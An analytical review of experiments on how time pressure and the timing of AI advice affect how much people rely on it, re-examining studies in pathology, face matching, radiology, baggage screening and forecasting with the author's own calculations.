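Face matching has only two possible answers, so researchers can only record whether a person switches. When the answer is a number, they can measure how much a person's answer changes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience.

The experts estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on many of the others. These were errors it really made, not ones added for the experiment.

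In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers chose 10 seconds because it was the average time of the fastest person in their pilot, so most participants probably had to hurry. After three-quarters of the time, the software blurred the image and the AI's advice. People could still answer after the countdown ended, which avoided missing answers but made the limit less strict.

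#### Weight of advice

The usual measure of how far someone moves is the weight of advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0, adopting it completely gives 1, and moving away from it to 30% gives −0.5.

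Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

relative reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The two measures agree unless the final estimate falls outside the range between the initial estimate and the advice. The person who moves from 40% to 30% after seeing 60% scores 0.25 on the second measure, as if they had moved toward the advice.

On this measure, average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). These averages cover both good and bad AI advice, excluding only cases where the initial estimate, the advice and the final estimate were identical, so they alone cannot show that over-reliance increased. Neither figure is obviously too high, because a person whose own estimate is independent of the AI's and about as accurate should move roughly halfway towards the AI's.

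Random variation may also have contributed to the increase. An expert who ignores the AI but happens to estimate 40% in one round and 50% in the next will score 0.5 if the AI's estimate was 60%. Since the measure never falls below zero, random moves away from the advice do not cancel out random moves towards it. The countdown made unaided estimates less accurate, with an average error of 15.3 percentage points compared with 13.6 without it. If it also made them less consistent from one round to the next, relative reliance would probably have risen even with no change in how people used the advice. Researchers could measure this effect with a control group that judged the images twice without the AI.

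Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts each final estimate from the person's initial estimate and the AI's. The AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the initial estimate's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This agrees with the other result but has a similar weakness. A hurried initial estimate is a poorer guide to what the same person will say two weeks later, so the AI's estimate may predict the final answer better only because both are related to the true percentage.

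The researchers analysed good and bad advice separately, but did not break those results down by time pressure. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the person's initial estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experts seem to have resisted worse advice without ignoring it. However, this comparison probably overstates how well they told good advice from bad, because people whose initial estimates were far off by chance would tend to move closer to the truth, and so to good advice, on a second attempt even without seeing the advice.

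#### How often and how badly they erred

An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to measuring over-reliance. It counts cases where an expert answered correctly alone but incorrectly after seeing wrong advice. An answer counts as correct if it falls on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one common genetic test.

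This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. It happened in 19 of the 280 estimates with a countdown and 19 of the 280 without one. The true difference could still be about four percentage points in either direction (own calculation), which is large compared with a rate of 7%. As in the face task, finding no difference is weak evidence that time pressure has no effect.

Experts corrected a wrong answer after good advice in another 29 cases. By this count, the AI introduced more errors than it corrected, even though it brought estimates closer to the true percentage on average. Some changes in both directions may have been unrelated to the AI, since an expert who hesitates between 24% and 26% can choose answers on different sides of the cutoff on different days.

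Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made the errors worse rather than more frequent. The final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 harmful cases without a countdown, compared with 27.8 in the 19 with one. Relative reliance in these cases was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

The researchers did not test either difference for significance. The 8.4-point gap has a 95% interval from about −4 to 21 and a p-value of about 0.19. The difference in reliance has a p-value of about 0.46 (own calculations, treating the cases as independent). Both differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison also involves different sets of images and people, because it includes only cases that had already gone wrong.

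#### When the AI shares the expert's mistake

Wrong advice can also do harm by confirming a wrong answer. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the same data to study cases where the expert and the AI erred in the same direction. They expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs.

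They found the opposite. For each point of difference between the AI's estimate and the expert's initial one, the final estimate differed from the AI's by 0.65 points without the countdown and 0.56 with it. They interpret the smaller figure as weaker confirmation bias, because the experts' use of the advice depended less on whether it matched their own view.

The figure can also serve as a measure of reliance. If people move a fraction w of the way towards the advice, 1 − w of the original gap remains. Values of 0.65 and 0.56 therefore correspond to weights on the advice of 0.35 and 0.44 (own calculation), so "less confirmation bias" and "more reliance on the AI" may describe the same change.

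This analysis comes closest to isolating how time affects responses to wrong advice, since it uses only cases where the AI and the expert erred in the same direction. But the researchers also selected cases in which the final answer was wrong by more than five points. This excludes cases where people successfully resisted the advice, so the result does not show how often people with more time would have resisted it.

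### Older evidence from baggage screening and visual search

Psychologists studied time pressure and automated advice before the current wave of AI. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 people with no screening experience to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Everyone did half the task alone and half with an automated aid that was right 85% of the time and showed its recommendation before the image appeared.

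After a brief glimpse of the whole bag, participants could see only the part of the image inside a small window, which they moved with the mouse. This let the researchers measure how much of each bag people inspected before answering. When a bag contained no threat, people inspected less of the image with the aid than without it. They seem to have accepted some of the aid's all-clears without checking fully, but the study found no significant evidence that the 5-second limit made this worse.

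Accuracy was 90.4% with a 10-second limit and 83.7% with a 5-second limit. The aid lowered average accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3%, and the researchers again found no evidence that its effect varied with the time limit. They suggest that their limits were looser than those in earlier studies that found more dependence, and that participants had little reason to depend on an aid less accurate than they were.

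That last explanation fits the 10-second limit better than the 5-second one. Sensitivity measures how well someone separates bags with threats from bags without them, regardless of how readily they raise the alarm. The aid's sensitivity was 2.59, while people's was 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5. People with 5 seconds were therefore worse than the aid and could have gained by relying on it more, but they did not clearly do so.

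Rieger and colleagues did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, but their figures suggest that false alarms misled people. On bags without a threat, accuracy was about 86.7% without the aid and 82.6% with it, while accuracy on bags with a threat barely changed. The aid gave a false alarm on 8 of every 30 threat-free bags. If its correct all-clears did no harm, the false alarms must have caused at least 15 extra wrong answers per 100 false alarms (own calculation). It is unknown whether the 5-second group was more vulnerable.

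A more accurate aid gave a different result. In Rieger and Manzey (2022), *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched for letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure reduced their sensitivity in detecting the letters when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image under time pressure and also when they had the aid, so the aid apparently made up for the checks they skipped. Even so, people with the aid always did worse than the aid alone, as in the later face-matching experiment.

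### More reliance is not always more over-reliance

The experiments by Hua et al. and Rosbach et al. suggest that people rely modestly more on AI advice overall when they have less time to look at the image. Neither experiment establishes that people become worse at rejecting wrong advice.

As with general wariness, the effect of general reliance on accuracy depends on how good the AI is. Suppose people in the face task switched to the system's answer five percentage points more often when their first answer differed from it, whether the system was right or wrong. The share of its wrong answers that they followed would rise by about two points, but their overall accuracy would rise by about 1.4 points. If the rates of initial disagreement stayed the same, this change would reduce accuracy only if the system were right less than about 58% of the time (own calculation).

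In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Time pressure made people depend on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when reliability was low. The researchers suggested time pressure as a possible remedy for people who rely too little on good automation.

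The image studies therefore contradict the alien puzzles less than they first appear to. In the puzzles, inferior advice was far more common, and the evidence stayed on the screen while people considered it. The non-significant result of the face task cannot show that the 18-point rise in the puzzles was a fluke, and the rise in changed answers does not count as a replication.

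## Whether the extra time comes before or after the advice

Extra time can come before the AI's advice, while a person forms a view of the case, or after it, while they settle on an answer, and its effects may differ. When researchers varied the two periods separately, people given longer to weigh the advice followed it more. Withholding the advice until people have looked at the case or answered it has had mixed effects, and most of these designs also change something other than the timing.

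In the student task, the record and the AI's prediction appeared together, so some participants may have used the 25 seconds to read the record first and then consider the prediction, while others may have started from the prediction and looked for reasons to reject it.

### More time to weigh the advice

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people spatial reasoning and counting tasks. Participants answered without the AI, then saw its suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers limited the time for each stage separately. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. With more time for the final answer, people were more likely to follow the AI, although they tended to keep their first answers.

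This seems to contradict the student task, where people with more time rejected more of the planted errors. But the theory of anchoring and adjustment predicts both results, because the two groups started from different places. Suppose that a person with unlimited time would settle on a compromise between their own answer and the AI's, giving the AI's answer a weight of w. In the time available, they get only a fraction k of the way from their starting point to that compromise. The weight they end up giving the advice is then:

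- 1 − k(1 − w) if they start from the AI's answer
- kw if they start from their own answer

If w is 0.5 and extra time raises k from 0.6 to 0.9, the weight on the AI's answer falls from 0.70 to 0.55 for someone who starts from that answer and rises from 0.30 to 0.45 for someone who starts from their own (own calculation, invented figures). Extra time brings both people closer to weighting the two answers equally, so the first relies on the AI less and the second relies on it more.

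A deadline could produce the same pattern without any anchoring. Keeping a first answer takes no time, but to change it people have to read the suggestion, compare it with the case and enter a new answer. A short final stage therefore makes them more likely to keep their first answer, whether or not it is correct.

Following the AI more often is over-reliance only when the AI is wrong, so this result alone doesn't show that a longer final stage increases over-reliance.

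Extra time before the advice may reduce reliance on it, as it did when Hua and colleagues gave people longer to look at pairs of faces. Looking longer helps people reach a better answer of their own. Extra time in the final stage, after they see the advice, may increase reliance because it gives them more opportunity to abandon that answer.

### A wait before the advice

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019), Park, Barber and colleagues delayed the advice by slowing the algorithm's responses. Separate groups, some online and some in person, used fast or slow algorithms for simple visual recognition tasks. People followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the responses were slow. Park's thesis on the same studies, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports that people interviewed afterwards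 had often spent the wait thinking about the task and comparing their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

This result is encouraging, because general wariness would have reduced reliance on good and bad algorithms alike. However, it is about the quality of whole algorithms rather than single recommendations. A good algorithm still makes some mistakes, and people who follow it more may accept more of them. To show that a delay reduces over-reliance, researchers would have to look separately at right and wrong recommendations from the same algorithm.

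People may also take a delay as a sign of how good the AI is. In seven studies with 1,928 participants, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people judged slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. The effect was reversed for human predictions. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* raises the opposite concern about current AI systems, that people may trust a slow system too much because they equate a longer wait with higher quality. Either reaction would change reliance even if nobody used the wait to think. Neither alone explains Park and colleagues' result, because their participants relied more on good algorithms and less on bad ones.

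#### Thirty seconds before a recommendation

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made some participants wait 30 seconds. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with, and gave a short explanation. It identified the right ingredient to remove for 75% of the meals.

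In the waiting design, a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the recommendation appeared. That was long for this task, since participants averaged about 35 seconds per meal over the whole study, including questionnaires (own calculation).

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the waiting design together with an answer-first design and one that showed the recommendation only when people clicked a button. They compared these three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think harder, with two that showed the recommendation immediately. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

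| | No AI | Recommendation shown immediately | Three cognitive forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was right (own calculation) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Over-reliance fell by 16 points (p = 0.003), but overall accuracy hardly changed. The forcing designs seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain, although a drop of that size could be due to chance. On the meals the AI got wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

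The published results don't show how much of the 16 points came from waiting. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but about 44 people used each design and each person saw three wrong recommendations with it, so a difference between two designs would have to exceed roughly 12 points to be significant. Over-reliance could have been 55% with the wait and about 44% with each of the other two, which would make the wait little more than half as effective as the three designs were on average (own calculation).

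The researchers also asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, because a delay only helps people who use it. Among those who enjoy it more, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing designs mainly help the first group. That is plausible, and other measures in the study support it, but the difference between the 20-point and 13-point falls could easily be due to chance (own calculation).

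### A first answer before the advice

An answer-first design delays the advice until the person has answered. In the alien puzzles, people using this design over-relied less under time pressure, but also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a difference in reliance but no clear difference in time.

In one experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI gave its confidence that each finding was present and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this information with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change. The radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for the others (one-sided p = 0.04).

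Comparing findings just above the 60% threshold with those just below it helps show how much the flags influenced radiologists, because the AI's confidence was almost the same for both. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 48% of the findings just above the threshold as present and 20% of those just below, a gap of 28 points. The answer-first group marked 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. That group rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing the flags, so most of its gap probably came from the X-rays themselves. The 13-point difference between the two gaps is a rough estimate of how much a flag sways someone who sees it from the start (own calculation).

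Fogliato and colleagues separated right and wrong advice for the findings on which they expected experts to agree most, where the reference diagnosis is most reliable. Over-reliance was 38% when the AI's assessment came immediately and 34% when it came later. Under-reliance was 4% and 6%, respectively. Both differences may be due to chance. If they are real, the delay did more harm than good. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, as this one was across all findings, disagreement with wrong advice must rise by almost 16 points for each point that disagreement with right advice rises to offset the added errors (own calculation), but here it rose by only two.

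The radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start averaged 189 seconds per X-ray, and those who answered first averaged 191. Some radiologists were much faster than others, so the true difference could be more than a minute (own calculation). Still, the similar averages suggest that asking for an answer before showing the AI's assessment can change reliance without adding time.

#### Conflicting advice in face matching

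In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three pre-registered experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was a real facial recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs, and its errors occurred naturally. The faces stayed on the screen until people answered.

In one experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without advice, 40 with the AI's answer shown alongside the faces, and 40 in an answer-first design, where they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy, and the small difference in accuracy between them was not significant. But the two designs led to different mistakes. The table shows how often final answers were wrong (own calculation from the published shares of all decisions).

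| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a conflicting first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers when the AI was right | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong final answers when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| All wrong final answers | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments together that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The final answers in this experiment show the reverse, since people in the answer-first design agreed with more of the AI's errors and more of its right answers.

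The discrepancy arises because Kokje and colleagues count an error as over-reliance only if the person saw the advice. When the AI was wrong, 26% of first answers were wrong too. With only two options, those people had given the same answer as the AI, so they never saw its advice and had no reason to reconsider. Kokje and colleagues count these cases separately. Another 12% of answers changed from right to wrong after the advice appeared. In the advice-first condition, people were wrong on 28% of the pairs the AI got wrong, only slightly more often than in the unaided first answers.

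The anchoring account would predict the opposite, that wrong advice does more harm when people see it before forming a view. One possible reason for the result is that a message that appears only when the AI disagrees draws more attention than a label on every pair. The result also rests on just nine pairs that the AI got wrong, three for each condition a person worked under (own calculation), so it may not hold for other faces.

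People in the answer-first design distinguished good advice from bad. When the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% if it was wrong. But people who corrected a mistake after seeing the advice were no more confident in their final answers than people whose final answers were wrong.

### Advice on request

Another way to delay advice is to let people decide whether to see it. In a second experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the face pairs they judged and could press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for 27% of the pairs where it was optional.

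People followed advice more when they asked for it than when the researchers displayed it automatically. People seem to ask when they are unsure, and an unsure person has good reason to follow an accurate AI. On pairs where they don't ask, they are more likely to have a confident answer already. Comparing the two sets of pairs therefore mixes the effect of the design with differences in difficulty and confidence, so it doesn't show that asking makes people more trusting.

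The remaining experiment shows this selection more clearly. All 77 participants saw the AI's answer on every pair. In one condition they also saw a rating of how similar the two faces were, and in the other they could press a key to see it. They asked for the rating on 13% of pairs, and on those pairs they followed the AI less. Requests were therefore associated with more reliance when they were for the AI's answer and less when they were for the rating. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for the AI's answer when they were undecided, and for the rating when they already doubted the answer. If so, their state of mind before the request largely explains how much they relied on the AI.

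A fair comparison includes every pair in the on-request condition, whether or not the person asked for the advice. When the AI was right, people with the option were slightly less accurate than people who always saw its answer (p = 0.049). When it was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate, but not significantly. Overall accuracy was about the same. These results fit the researchers' conclusion about a trade-off better than their answer-first experiment does, but much of the change came from people not seeing the advice at all. On pairs where people didn't see the advice, they neither followed nor rejected it, whether or not they agreed with the AI.

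One of the three designs that Buçinca and colleagues grouped together showed the AI's advice only on request, so the same selection may account for part of the 16-point fall in over-reliance. Someone who never clicks the button can still choose the same wrong ingredient as the AI, but the AI cannot have influenced that choice.

### Separating the delay from the first answer

An experiment that compares answer-first with advice-first measures the combined effect of several changes. People who answer first look at the case without the AI, which may take longer. They have to reach a conclusion instead of gathering impressions. They also record that conclusion, so changing it later means admitting that it was wrong.

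People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may resist it largely because they are committed to their first answer. The answer-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. Fogliato and colleagues point to earlier research on why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including the effort of reopening a finished analysis. This kind of resistance protects people from wrong advice, but it also keeps them from using correct advice.

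Keeping a first answer can be reasonable, since a radiologist who has studied an X-ray carefully may have good reason to trust the diagnosis. But people in the face-matching experiment gave way to contradictory advice 44% of the time. The difference between 5% and 44% could reflect expertise, the kind of task, or the effort of revising one of 33 entries compared with pressing a key. These rates don't show how often people would have changed their minds if they had only thought about the case without recording an answer.

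A delay without a first answer would help to isolate commitment. Suppose that people have 25 seconds for each case in one of three arrangements:

- They see the case and the AI's recommendation together for all 25 seconds.
- They see the case alone for 15 seconds and with the recommendation for the last 10, then answer once.
- They have the same 15 and 10 seconds, but must also record a first answer before the recommendation appears.

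The first two arrangements allow the same total time, so a difference between them would come from when people see the advice. The second and third differ only in whether people have to reach and record a first answer, so comparing them would show the effect of that requirement. To find out whether extra time before the advice helps, researchers could lengthen the 15 seconds in the second arrangement and leave the 10 seconds unchanged.

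The waiting design in the meal experiment resembles the second arrangement, but participants saw a message presenting the delay as time the AI needed. They may have taken that as a sign of effort, difficulty or poor quality. A neutral instruction to study the case before the recommendation appears would avoid that impression.

No design can stop people from privately settling on an answer during the delay, but lengthening the last 10 seconds, when they can see the advice, could show whether they do. If people start from their own answer, the anchoring account predicts that more time with the advice will make them follow it more, as in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. If they wait for the recommendation and start from that, more time should make them follow it less.

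## What disagreement with the AI can and cannot show

In the student task, people rejected more of the planted errors when they had more time, and Rastogi and colleagues concluded that time reduces anchoring. The result shows which answers people gave but not how they reached them, so the researchers rely on the argument that disagreement with the AI measures anchoring. That argument works only if extra time changes nothing else that affects the answers.

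### Anchoring as an exponent

The argument uses the researchers' biased Bayesian model, which adds exponents to Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining evidence. The exponent α applies to the record, β to the AI's recommendation and γ to the prior odds, and different values describe different biases. Anchoring is a β above 1. Confirmation bias is a γ above 1, which means people cling to what they already believed. A β below −1 describes people who see weak evidence for an answer and move towards the opposite one.

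Taking logarithms shows what the model implies for disagreement. Let E be the logarithm of the odds by which the record, as the person reads it, favours the answer the AI did not give. Let A be the logarithm of the odds that the AI is right. If passes and fails are equally common, the person rejects the AI's prediction when:

αE > βA

If β rises and nothing else changes, the person agrees with the AI more often. When β is 1, they agree at what Rastogi and colleagues call a natural baseline rate, and as β grows without limit, they always agree. The researchers therefore use the rate of agreement to measure anchoring. They add that it should be measured on cases that give people a reason to disagree with the AI, as the planted errors did.

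By this reasoning, stronger anchoring produces more agreement, but less agreement doesn't necessarily mean weaker anchoring, because α, E and A also affect the answer. Extra time to read a record is very likely to change E. Because β and A appear only as a product, "pass" and "fail" answers alone cannot distinguish a person who gives the AI too much weight from one who overestimates its accuracy.

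Collins also points out that "pass" or "fail" answers may not show whether people adjust away from the AI's answer, as in the theory of anchoring, or defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to. Someone who moves most of the way from "pass" to "fail" still answers "pass", just like someone who never moved. Participants' confidence ratings after each answer might have revealed some of these partial adjustments, but the published results don't include the ratings.

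### What participants had reason to believe

Collins's main objection is that participants had good reason to trust the AI, since the training cases had confirmed the claim that it was 85% accurate. An AI with that accuracy is right 5.7 times for every time it is wrong, so a person who believes the claim should overrule it only when the record favours the other answer by more than 5.7 to 1. The AI's predictions in the test were only 58.3% accurate, so 1.4 to 1 would have been enough (own calculation). Participants whose evidence against the AI fell between those two ratios followed wrong advice because they believed the experimenters' 85% figure.

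Collins thinks the AI's answer is better described as a prior than as an anchor, because people start with a belief about the AI's accuracy and revise it as they see evidence. A strong prior should change slowly. For example, if one of his children tells him that a coin is normal and then tosses two heads, he barely changes his mind about the coin.

An analyst who ignored how accurate people believe the AI to be could find severe anchoring where there was none. A person who believes the AI is 85% accurate and weighs it correctly behaves the same as a person who knows it is 58.3% accurate and has a β of 5.2 (own calculation). Rastogi and colleagues define the AI's part of the formula as the decision-maker perceives it, so the first person has a β of 1 and no anchoring bias.

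The objection also applies to their second experiment. They hypothesized that anchoring lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong, and they took as support the finding that people with advice did worse in those cases than people working alone. Collins replies that people could have avoided this loss only by ignoring the AI completely. He adds that the data equally support the hypothesis that anchoring raises accuracy when the AI is right. Any sensible use of imperfect advice has both effects.

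### How an unbiased person could produce the same result

A simple model shows that people could go from rejecting 48% of the planted errors to rejecting 67% without any anchoring. Suppose that a person believes the AI is 85% accurate and gives everything its proper weight, so that α and β are both 1. They read the record imperfectly, so E varies from one reading to the next. Assume that when the AI is wrong, E follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance 2m, which is the usual form for someone who interprets noisy evidence correctly. The share of wrong predictions they reject is then:

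d_wrong = Φ((m − ln 5.67) / √(2m))

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If m is about 1.65, the typical reading favours the right answer by 5.2 to 1, just short of the required 5.7 to 1, and the person rejects 48% of the errors. If m is about 2.77, the typical reading favours the right answer by 16 to 1, and the person rejects 67% of the errors. The whole effect, a rise from 48% to 67%, therefore requires 1.7 times as much evidence (own calculation), which is about the same as reading ten equally informative items instead of six.

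The anchoring account can produce the same two numbers. Suppose people read the record equally well at both times (m = 2.77), but β falls from 1.7 to 1. The table compares the two accounts (own calculation).

| | Better reading, no anchoring: 10 seconds | Better reading, no anchoring: 25 seconds | Same reading, weaker anchoring: 10 seconds | Same reading, weaker anchoring: 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
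| Rejects wrong advice | 48% | 67% | 48% | 67% |
| Rejects right advice | 3% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Accuracy without the AI | 82% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The accounts predict the same result for wrong advice, which is all the published test covered. For right advice, their predictions differ by about two percentage points. Experiment 1 could not have detected a difference that small, because chance alone would typically shift the difference between 10 and 25 seconds on the 28 unaltered cases by about 2.3 points (own calculation).

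The model is only an illustration. Real participants differ from one another, and the experimenters planted the errors in cases that the AI had originally got right, so those records were probably clearer than average. The model shows that rejection rates in the student task would look the same if people had been free of anchoring, but it doesn't show that they were.

### The missing no-advice baseline

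The two accounts differ most in how well people would do without the AI. Under the first, their accuracy would rise from 82% to 88% with more time, and under the second it would stay the same. Experiment 1 had no group working without the AI, and the one in Experiment 2 always had 25 seconds, so neither experiment shows how an extra 15 seconds affects people working alone.

More time probably helps people. They did better with it on logic puzzles without an AI, on the reasoning question without a chatbot, and in the face-matching task, where they answered before seeing the advice. None of these gains can come from weaker anchoring on an AI.

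A baseline could even reverse the interpretation of Experiment 1. Suppose people working alone would get 90% of the eight altered cases right at either length of time. Under the same model, rejection rates of 48% and 67% would then mean β fell from 2.0 to 1.2, so people were anchored and time helped. If they would get 80% right, the same rates would mean β fell from 0.9 to 0.4 (own calculation). People would then have given the AI slightly too little weight when hurried and far too little when they had more time, judged by the accuracy they had been told it had.

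The nearest available figure for accuracy without the AI comes from Experiment 2, where people working alone with 25 seconds were right on about 70% of the cases that the AI got right. If the planted errors in Experiment 1 were equally hard, people who rejected 67% of them were almost ignoring the AI. But the cases were different and may have been easier.

#### An experiment that estimated the exponents

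Researchers can estimate the exponents if the same person judges a case both with and without the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with chest X-rays. Of their 227 radiologists, 68 assessed the same patients both ways. Some waited at least two weeks between readings, while the others finished all their assessments without the AI before starting those with it. All of them stated the probability that each condition was present, which gives much more information than a yes or no.

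In the best-fitting version of the model, the exponent on the AI's evidence was 0.26 and the exponent on the radiologist's own evidence was 0.88. If the radiologists had anchored on the AI, its exponent would have been the larger of the two. With an exponent of 0.26, an AI prediction that justified odds of 5.7 to 1 would be treated as if it justified only 1.6 to 1 (own calculation). The result shows that experts can move towards an AI's answer and still give it too little weight. It doesn't show how time affects the exponents, because the radiologists had no time limit.

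Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading. Both came from the same X-ray, so the AI's estimate added less information than the radiologists assumed.

This matters for the student task because the formula Rastogi and colleagues use also treats the record and the AI's prediction as separate evidence. In Experiment 1, the AI had no private source of information that could make up for a misleading record. Its prediction was mostly a summary of what participants could read for themselves. People who have read only half of the record have good reason to rely on that summary, but once they have read and understood all of it, they should give the summary little extra weight. The right value of β therefore falls as people read more. Even if an experiment proved that β fell with time, participants might have been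 reasoning well at both times rather than overcoming a bias.

### When extra disagreement pays

Someone deciding whether to slow people down may not care why they disagree more, as long as their decisions improve. For an AI with accuracy p, a rise of x points in disagreement with wrong advice stops paying when disagreement with right advice rises by:

y = x(1 − p) / p

The table applies this to the 19-point rise from Experiment 1 (own calculation).

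| Accuracy of the AI | Gain in accuracy if disagreement with right advice does not change | Rise in disagreement with right advice that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 58.3%, as in the predictions participants saw | 7.9 points | 13.6 points |
| 66.5%, as on all the test records | 6.4 points | 9.6 points |
| 85%, as participants were told | 2.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 92.3%, as in the face-matching task | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |

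Extra time could make people much more suspicious of correct advice without doing harm overall if the AI is as poor as the one in the test. But with an AI as good as the one participants had heard about, a 3.4-point rise in disagreement with correct advice would cancel the benefit, and Experiment 1 could easily have missed a rise of that size.

The experimenters' changes to the AI's predictions account for much of this difference. Before they reversed eight correct predictions, the AI was right on 29 of the 36 cases, or 81%. At that accuracy, a 4.6-point rise in disagreement with correct advice would have cancelled the gain. Planting the errors nearly tripled the rise needed to do so (own calculation). The experimenters needed the errors to test their hypothesis, but the errors also gave people good reason to doubt the AI.

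The formula counts all mistakes equally, which may be wrong in practice. If following a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point for the 92.3%-accurate AI rises from 1.6 to 7.9 points (own calculation). A hospital worried about missed tumours might therefore accept many needless second looks.

### Evidence that people reject too much good advice

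Collins suspects that if the AI in the student task had really been 85% accurate, the researchers would have found "insufficient anchoring". People usually do worse than a good statistical model, and when they can change its answers, they tend to change them too much.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. The participants could use a statistical model and were told, truthfully, that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, 32% chose the model. When they could make limited changes to its forecasts, about three-quarters chose the model.

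Another group saw the model's forecast with each student's record and could use it as they liked, much as in the student task. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that this group anchored on the model's forecasts and that this improved their performance by preventing large errors. Reducing anchoring in this experiment might therefore have made their forecasts less accurate.

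Collins reanalysed the data for the people who chose the model and could then alter its forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as the unaltered model, but those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount did worse than it.

The same thing happens with other kinds of judgement. PsyPost describes a lie-detection experiment in which people working with a 90%-accurate AI were right only 76% of the time, so they must have rejected at least 16% of its right answers (own calculation). With a second AI that was 54% accurate, people were right 57% of the time.

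#### What the meta-analyses add

These examples fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that studies with different measures could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

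People and AI together beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

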